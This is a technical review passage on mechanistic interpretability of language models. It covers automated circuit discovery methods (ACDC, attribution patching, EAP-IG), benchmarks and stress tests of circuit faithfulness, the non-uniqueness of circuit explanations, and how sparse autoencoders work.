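On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found all 68 by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the hand-built circuit and made up about a quarter of the 262 edges in its reference version. On the indirect-object task, an eight-minute run returned nine heads, which were enough to do the task. All nine were among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed.

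That run missed the negative name movers, the heads that make the right name less likely. ACDC found them only at a much lower threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included several heads that are not in the hand-built circuit. When the team scored edges by logit difference instead of KL divergence, no threshold recovered the negative heads, because removing them does not hurt performance on that metric.

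Because ACDC's results depend on an adjustable threshold, Conmy and colleagues tried many thresholds and summarised the results as an area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 if the method separates the circuit's edges from all others perfectly and around 0.5 if it guesses. With KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task, 0.85 on greater-than and 0.98 on the documentation task, ahead of two pruning methods that the team had adapted for comparison. With each task's own metric, the first two scores fell to 0.59 and 0.46. The paper's headline result, the 68-edge run, used the task's own metric, a setting in which ACDC did no better than guessing across all thresholds.

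ACDC's results also depended on which values replaced the original activations. On the compiled transformers, it scored only 0.68 and 0.20 with activations from corrupted prompts, but it recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. On the indirect-object task, switching to zeros lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.54.

To test whether the methods find circuits that don't exist, the team shuffled the weights of a small model that could complete repeated patterns and searched it again. ACDC's circuits reproduced the original behaviour far better in the trained network than in the shuffled one. The pruning methods could partly reproduce it even from shuffled weights, which suggests that they are more prone to finding false circuits.

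### Human circuits as the answer key

All of these AUC scores assume that the human circuits are right. Conmy and colleagues doubted that they were fully reliable, and the way they built the "ground truth" shows why. Wang and colleagues had described classes of heads and the flow of information between classes. To turn this into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. Many of the resulting 1,041 edges were included by convention, not because an experiment showed that they matter.

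When an algorithm's circuit differs from a hand-built one, the hand-built one may be wrong. In the documentation task, ACDC recovered five of the eight heads in the hand-built circuit. Two of the three missing heads, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added manually, were irrelevant on the prompts used. Only the third looks like a real miss, and it had a supporting role. ACDC also returned a head outside the original eight, which the two researchers had later added to improve performance. The extra heads in the large indirect-object run might likewise be errors or discoveries, but an AUC counts them as errors either way.

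Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ACDC repeats the kind of patching that people used to find the circuits, on similar prompts and with similar corruptions. It can reveal that a researcher searched carelessly or stopped at a convenient result, but it is much less likely to reveal a flaw in patching itself, such as the tendency of redundant heads to look unimportant. The rediscovery tests therefore support the early papers' claims about which heads and MLPs carry the behaviour on these prompts. They don't test the claims about what each head does, because ACDC doesn't identify the heads' functions.

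### Gradients in place of experiments

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and its larger runs on GPT-2 small took several hours. In a much bigger model each pass costs more and there are more edges to test. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the experiments with an estimate, building on an idea of the researcher Neel Nanda. If an edge carries the value $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the normal prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, and $L$ is the metric, then

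$$L(\text{edge patched})-L(\text{clean})\;\approx\;(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The difference on the right is how much patching would change the edge's value, and the derivative is how fast the metric changes as that value starts to change. One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives all the values. One backward pass, the same computation used in training, gives all the derivatives, because every edge into a node shares the derivative at that node's input. Three passes are therefore enough to score every edge in the model. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a reduction from $O(|E|)$ forward passes, where $|E|$ is the number of edges, to a small constant number of forward and backward passes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top $k$.

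EAP matched the human circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was odd, since EAP only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures, and the approximation was poor. In the documentation model, EAP's estimates explained 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. When a worse measurement agrees better with the human circuits, we should have less confidence in the measurement, the circuits or both. Syed and colleagues noted that imperfect human circuits add noise to the comparison, and that the comparison is impossible for any task people don't yet understand.

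The estimate fails completely where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric depends on one activation $a$ as $\max(0,\,1-a)$, and that $a$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching raises the metric from 0 to 1. But the derivative at $a=2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the derivative over several points between the two inputs. In their method, EAP-IG, the score of an edge from node $u$ to node $v$ is

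$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)}{\partial z_v},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them, and the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. With $m=5$, the value the paper uses, and an activation that moves in step with the input, the example has derivatives at $a=0.4$, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. They are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average, −0.4, times the change of −2 gives 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

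Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov also changed the test. They corrupted every edge outside the circuit and measured faithfulness, rather than counting overlap with human circuits. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks they tested in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. Neither method could fully replace experiments, though. On the indirect-object task, both levelled off at a faithfulness of around 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores passed 0.8.

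EAP's circuits shared many nodes with the human ones, but high overlap did not guarantee faithfulness. The same was true between tasks. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for matching a capital to its country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. A few edges can determine whether a circuit works, and overlap counts them the same as any others. Measuring faithfulness does not require a human-found circuit for comparison, although the scores are sensitive to how researchers compute them.

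### How the methods rank now

ACDC and plain EAP now mostly serve as points of comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark with four tasks, including the indirect-object task and grade-school science questions, and with models from GPT-2 small up to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, they defined faithfulness as

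$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. They computed $f$ for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the edges, so that no method could benefit from a lucky threshold. One summary score, CPR, is the area under the resulting curve and rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other, CMD, is the area between the curve and $f=1$. It is zero if circuits of every size behave exactly like the model, and so fits the aim of explaining a model better.

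The table gives CMD scores for some of the methods, and lower is better. The last column instead gives the AUC over edges, where higher is better, for a transformer that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
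| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs had the best average scores on both CPR and CMD. Patching every edge, which EAP-IG is meant to approximate, was excellent on GPT-2 small but poor on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method takes so much compute, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are patched together. All the gradient methods were weaker on the hard science questions than on the indirect-object task, which researchers had been studying for years.

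Only the known-circuit column has a correct answer to compare against. In that column, the method with the best overall score did slightly worse than plain EAP, so a method can reproduce a model's behaviour well without being the best at finding the edges that produce it. The column covers only one artificial model, so it shouldn't settle the ranking.

Later work has improved on these results without changing the overall conclusions much. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark and had three teams in its circuit track. One team averaged the scores of four methods and got the best CPR. Another discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples, which gave very low CMD on most tasks but 0.45 on one where EAP-IG had 0.14. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still cites the input-averaging version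 of EAP-IG as the best on average. *CircuitKIT* (2026) combines thirteen discovery algorithms in one library with six shared diagnostics.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses constructed circuits as its ground truth because it finds no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real transformers. A compiler turns a short program into transformer weights, and further training produces a new transformer with the same circuit but more natural weights. The benchmark has 25 cases for development and 16 held back for testing. It avoids the circularity of judging algorithms against circuits that people found, but only by using models designed to contain a clean circuit.

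### Do dictionary features mark the model's variables?

Mueller and colleagues also tested methods for finding where a model stores an intermediate result. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the model might first compute the position of the right answer and then look up the letter at that position. To test a candidate location, the researchers replace its value with the one from another prompt and check whether the output changes as it would if the intermediate result were stored there.

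The methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. SAE features generally did no better than "neurons", meaning the individual dimensions of any hidden vector, not just the MLP neurons of earlier circuit work. For the position of the right answer in Llama-3.1, the predicted change occurred 58% of the time with SAE features and 66% with neurons, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions by training on the hypothesis itself, reached 77%.

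That training gives distributed alignment search an advantage, so its lead over SAEs is unsurprising. Its lead over plain dimensions is more informative because it supports the claim in *Zoom In* that features are directions and need not line up with single units. The SAEs, which researchers train without a hypothesis, failed to pick out these directions. But people chose the variables, and models may not use them all. No method found convincing evidence of a "carry the one" step in two-digit addition.

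Using new data, the benchmark team repeated the analysis of the S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit. The team could separate the position signal from the name signal by assigning them to different heads, and could do so more accurately by finding directions within the heads. This confirmed part of what the heads do as well as where they are.

### The same algorithm in other models

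A circuit in GPT-2 small could be an accident of one training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to look for the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, and those for two other simple tasks, in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They studied models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training.

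For the indirect-object task, the researchers followed the original analysis to work out the circuit of the 160-million-parameter model at the end of training, then measured how much of the effect at each step of the circuit passed through the expected heads. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the share was generally above 50%, and it was above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. It stayed stable through training once the circuit had formed. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, in line with Olsson and colleagues' results.

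The individual heads were less stable during training than the algorithm they carried out. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, while the model's performance held steady. A list of heads may therefore be accurate for only one checkpoint of a model, even when the description of their roles stays accurate for much longer.

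Pythia's circuits also differed from GPT-2's. Heads that suppress repeated names hurt performance in GPT-2 but helped in Pythia, where they suppressed the wrong name. The smallest model with a working circuit used no duplicate token heads. Because Tigges and colleagues tested for the types of head that earlier papers had described, they were more likely to confirm the known algorithm than to discover a different one working alongside it. Still, they could have found low shares, which would have counted against the hand-built account, and they did not. They warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions, and that evidence from one family of models is not conclusive.

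### Locating parts and explaining them

An algorithm's output still needs interpretation. When researchers applied ACDC to a new behaviour, the choice of "he" or "she" in sentences like "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", it returned a path through GPT-2 small that included an MLP at the word "is", a position nobody had expected to matter. The researchers then had to inspect attention patterns and run more patching experiments to work out how information about the name travelled through that position.

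The gap between locating and explaining is clearest in a study of a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied the manual methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, to learn how it gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% on this format, about the same as guessing, so they could not have studied the mechanism in a small model of the same family.

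The team succeeded in locating the parts. They calculated each component's direct contribution to the logits, and 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 recovered most of the model's performance on the six subjects they used. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Other heads gather information from the text of the right answer and pass it to the correct letter heads.

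The team then tried to work out what the correct letter heads represent. On ordinary questions, they could reduce the queries and keys that pick out the letter to three dimensions without hurting performance, and these dimensions seemed to stand for "the Nth item in a list". But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, though the model did badly on that version. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a mixture of a general list position and something specific to the letters A to D. They wrote the mechanism as a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are only approximately right and that the missing detail probably matters for unusual inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

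## Stress tests: is a circuit that passes the right one?

Researchers usually accept a circuit because it reproduces the model's behaviour when they disable everything else. Wang and colleagues reported a score of this kind, 87%, for the indirect-object circuit, and researchers now rank search algorithms by similar faithfulness scores. Since 2024 several groups have stress-tested such circuits. Some changed the prompts or the way they disabled the rest of the model, and others looked for different circuits that score just as well.

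### The score depends on the ablation

Researchers can disable part of a model by replacing its output with zeros, averages over a set of reference prompts, or values from one corrupted prompt (resampling). They can replace a component's whole output (a node) or only what it sends to one later component (an edge).

A small invented model shows how much these choices matter. Three heads, P, Q and R, contribute to the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. On the test prompt, P contributes 3 and R contributes 1. Q would contribute 2 alone, but it also reads P's output, which lowers its contribution to 1. The model's logit difference is therefore 5. A researcher proposes a circuit in which P and Q each act directly on the output, leaving out R and the connection from P to Q. R contributes an average of 0.5 on the reference prompts and −0.5 on the corrupted prompt. P contributes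 nothing on the reference prompts or the corrupted prompt.

| Replacement value | Nodes replaced | Edges replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 (80%) | 3 + 2 + 0 = 5 (100%) |
| Average | 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 (90%) | 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5 (110%) |
| Corrupted prompt | 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5 (70%) | 3 + 2 − 0.5 = 4.5 (90%) |

Replacing nodes affects only R, because P and Q both belong to the circuit and stay connected. Replacing edges also cuts the connection from P to Q. The perfect score in the table comes from two errors that cancel, because the circuit loses R's contribution and gains the same amount from Q.

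Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also retested published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of edges but tested by replacing nodes with averages. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median faithfulness score was well over 100%. This was worrying because edge replacement is the test that best matches the original claim. Replacing nodes with values from corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the node score, and even changing the number of prompts used to compute the average affected the result.

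The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On the real circuit, the second method gave substantially higher scores. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

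The Python documentation circuit was similarly sensitive. A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays also did much worse when tested with values from corrupted prompts than with averages, although the researchers who found it were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact.

Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had recovered the circuits of compiled transformers only when it replaced activations with zeros. In one of these models, a disputed edge carries only the positions of the tokens. These are the same on every prompt, so substituting activations from a corrupted prompt preserves them, and the circuit can do without the edge. Substituting zeros erases them, which makes the edge necessary. The reference circuits had been defined for zero ablation. Once the researchers adjusted them to match the ablation being used, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered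 both compiled circuits perfectly.

Some of the disagreement between scores therefore arises because the tests measure different things. If activations outside the indirect-object circuit are replaced with zeros, the circuit must include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. If they are replaced with averages over sentences full of names, the circuit only has to pick the right name. This difference does not justify testing nodes when the claim is about edges, or explain why scores vary between prompts.

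### Tests with a pass mark

A faithfulness score doesn't come with a threshold for how good is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements into statistical tests. The first, equivalence, concerns preserved behaviour. If $s$ is the task score, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, each should beat the other about equally often on random prompts:

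$$\left|\,P\big(s(C(x))>s(M(x))\big)-\tfrac12\,\right|<0.1.$$

The second, independence, tests localisation. After researchers knock out the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's. If the two still vary together, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.

The third is minimality. To measure the effect of removing a useless edge, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and removed one of the path's edges, repeating this many times. They called an edge in the original circuit unnecessary if the evidence ruled out that removing it had a larger effect than 90% of these removals.

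| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit fails the first test if it does even slightly worse than the model on nearly every prompt. Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the data showed no significant discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one.

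The minimality failures may be partly an artefact of converting heads into edges. Shi and colleagues found they could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and half of those in the greater-than circuit without loss of faithfulness. But they took their set-up from the ACDC experiments, for which Conmy and colleagues had expanded classes of heads into long lists of edges by convention, whereas Wang and colleagues had claimed minimality for heads.

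The circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. Knocking out any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But the results still depended on the ablation method. When activations were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This absurd result disappeared when activations were replaced with zeros. The hand-built circuits clearly contain important parts, but the evidence is against treating them as complete and exact.

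### New prompts for the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' rule of discarding the repeated name gives no answer if both names occur twice. They had used such sentences to fool the model but had not run the circuit on them. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran both the model and the circuit on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One prompt has John and Mary going to the store, adds that "Mary was happy", and ends with "John gave a drink to". On prompts like this, GPT-2 small still preferred the right name about 89% of the time.

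| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the full model on prompts that the circuit's own rule could not solve, and the ablation caused this. In the circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the duplicate token heads, and the ablation replaces all paths outside the circuit with averages. The repetition of "Mary" therefore never reaches those heads, and the S-inhibition heads always steer attention away from "John". In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

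Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original path patching on the new prompts. They recovered all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original circuit, and needed only ten extra edges for each additional "Mary". The enlarged circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference. The heads that Wang and colleagues found therefore remained important on the new prompts and mostly kept their roles, but the simple rule was incomplete. This may be partly because it leaves out a preference for name order. One previous token head attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and the model does better when that name is the correct answer.

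Automated searches give less favourable results. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for variants of the same task. Circuits found on one variant were faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs. For the indirect-object task, all three models had pairs in which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. The models may use several mechanisms, or EAP-IG may select different edges for the same mechanism. Nainani and colleagues' result supports the second explanation for their own prompts, but they tested only two extensions of one sentence pattern.

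### Many explanations of one small network

Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

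They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a logical formula and looking for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested each candidate with interchange interventions, swapping in values from another input, as Mueller and colleagues did to locate intermediate results. With only two formulas, they found 159 assignments of neurons that passed perfectly.

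As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, but did not generally reduce it to one.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. Explanations of these networks are not identifiable by the tests that circuit researchers use. A typical study finds one circuit, gives it one interpretation and shows that both pass. If thousands of others would pass too, passing is weak evidence of which steps the network takes. This matters for safety audits because someone who disabled one pathway to a dangerous behaviour could leave another intact.

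The counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. In one worked example, two of the four formulas that fitted a network used the same pairs of neurons and differed only in whether a high activation meant true or false. XOR also has only four input combinations, so there are few observations to rule out candidates. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and researchers have since found rival circuits in language models.

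In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, about as many as chance would produce. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Chen and colleagues concluded that circuit discovery finds real mechanisms, but that each is one of many.

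Their own figures are a reason for caution about that conclusion. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining network contained all but 96 edges of the second. Either the second circuit needs those shared edges, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off. If it works only in isolation, a circuit's success in isolation is poor evidence that the intact model uses it.

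### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes an equivalent check for neural networks, in which researchers run their whole analysis on a network with random weights and see whether the explanation fits just as well.

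The paper demonstrates this with probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. At every layer, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but their results were never statistically distinguishable from those on 100 copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers. A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the locations of places. By the final layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on its random counterparts.

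The test itself is simple. If $T$ measures how well an explanation fits and the researchers examine $B$ random networks, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks with } T\ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, $p$ is $1/21$, or just under 0.05.

These experiments concern probes. For circuits, the paper relies on earlier work, including Méloux and colleagues' finding that untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had multiple explanations. Those networks differ from the salmon because they do compute the gate. ACDC had also already done well on a similar control, in which Conmy and colleagues ran it on a network with shuffled weights. The control is still worth applying to every method, including sparse autoencoders, but it has not shown that the hand-built circuits are illusions.

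*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would declare which questions about the model it must answer ($\mu$), which kinds of explanation they allow ($\mathcal E$) and how they measure errors ($D$). The best explanation $e$ in $\mathcal E$ then minimises

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(\text{model's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big].$$

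If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one the algorithm returned. They should also report how much the result varies with the data and settings. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### Can better tests narrow the set?

The same paper gives an example in which they can. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. This is the kind of OR gate that misled ACDC. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. But if A is set to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the correct circuit, the one with both nodes.

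When at least one candidate fits exactly, adding interventions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. But someone has to know which interventions to try, and that is the hard part in a large model. Méloux and colleagues' 159 assignments had already passed tests with interchange interventions.

Others question whether a unique answer is necessary. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms and make identical predictions. Any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a model. This defence is less useful to the programme of *Zoom In*, whose goal was to find out what the network itself computes.

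Circuits that look different may also be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. All the circuits were for copying a token that had appeared earlier, but they were extracted using tokens of different frequencies. Their edges differed, yet circuits found on rare tokens worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared edges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

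That study also found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, could raise accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Miller and colleagues had found that keeping only the selected edges gave the higher score on the indirect-object circuit. Because the difference can go in either direction, researchers cannot correct for the choice of test with a simple rule.

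### Which criticisms reach the hand-built work

Instability between runs is mainly a problem for automation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from EAP and its variants changed considerably when the researchers resampled the data. Even exact patching effects varied from prompt to prompt in GPT-2 small, and a cutoff can turn small fluctuations into different circuits. Better algorithms have reduced the problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 97% between runs with different random seeds on an image-classification task. Such repeatability is necessary but doesn't show that a circuit is correct.

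*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes some of the variation to mixing sentence templates that activate different circuits. This criticism also applies to the early work. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, so their 26 heads could be a mix of several smaller circuits.

The choice of unit is another shared problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs recurred across examples of a task, but removing one task's circuit hurt an unrelated task about as much. Circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. The overlap between tasks came largely from MLPs, so the finding applies more to the greater-than circuit and ACDC's circuits than to Wang and colleagues' attention heads.

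When the main evidence for a circuit is a faithfulness score, sensitivity to ablation and rival explanations are problems for hand-built and automated circuits alike. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits are the most exposed to these problems. The curve detectors and the induction heads of toy models have further support, because researchers read their mechanisms from the weights and tested predictions that did not depend on ablation. Reading weights does not guarantee a unique answer, as the XOR networks show, but a rival account of the curve detectors would also have to explain why neurons with hand-set weights respond to curves in nearly the same way as the detectors do.

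## Learned dictionaries and the part they fail to reconstruct

Most of the circuits in these stress tests consisted of attention heads, MLP layers or neurons, so even a unique and perfectly faithful circuit would not show what its parts represent. From 2023, researchers looked for parts that were easier to interpret. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set, and a second network might learn that set from example activations.

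### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in a model, such as an MLP layer or the residual stream, and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the form

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

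The first equation is the encoder. It produces one number for every feature in the dictionary, and the ReLU step sets negative numbers to zero. The second is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, with length one, and the reconstruction $\hat x$ adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation $z_i$. Training adjusts both matrices and the biases $b$ to minimise

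$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, so training favours reconstructing each input with little activation. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The features aren't specified in advance, so people, or another language model, work out what each one means afterwards from the texts that activate it.

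Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's activations are just two numbers. Korean text has the direction $(1,0)$, citations $(-0.6,\,0.8)$ and web addresses $(-0.6,\,-0.8)$. The first number is polysemantic because it falls by the same amount for a citation as for a web address. An SAE has learned all three directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with no biases.

| Features present | $x$ | $z$ (Korean, citation, web) | $\hat x$ | Squared error |
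|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation at strength 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Citation at 2, Korean at 1 | (−0.2, 1.6) | (0, 1.4, 0) | (−0.84, 1.12) | 0.64 |

When only the citation is present, the encoder computes −1.2, 2 and −0.56. The ReLU then sets the two negative numbers to zero, which leaves the right answer. When Korean text is also present, the two directions interfere, so the SAE misses the Korean text completely and underestimates the citation.

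The penalty also shrinks the activations. With $\lambda=0.1$, an activation of 1.95 for the lone citation gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoided this shrinkage with TopK, a variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest encoder outputs.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Before turning to dictionaries, Bricken, Olah and colleagues tried to train networks without polysemantic neurons and concluded that this could not work for language models. They explained why with an example in which one neuron is either on or off and four equally common features each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires for two features,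 the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

The remaining option was to unfold an existing network. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of those neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, they found separate features for Arabic script, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing computer data as text. When they held a feature at a high value, the model produced text that matched their interpretation of it. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

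The result also gave some support to the universality claim in *Zoom In*. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start and trained a new SAE on it. For each feature in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second that fired most similarly across a set of texts. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

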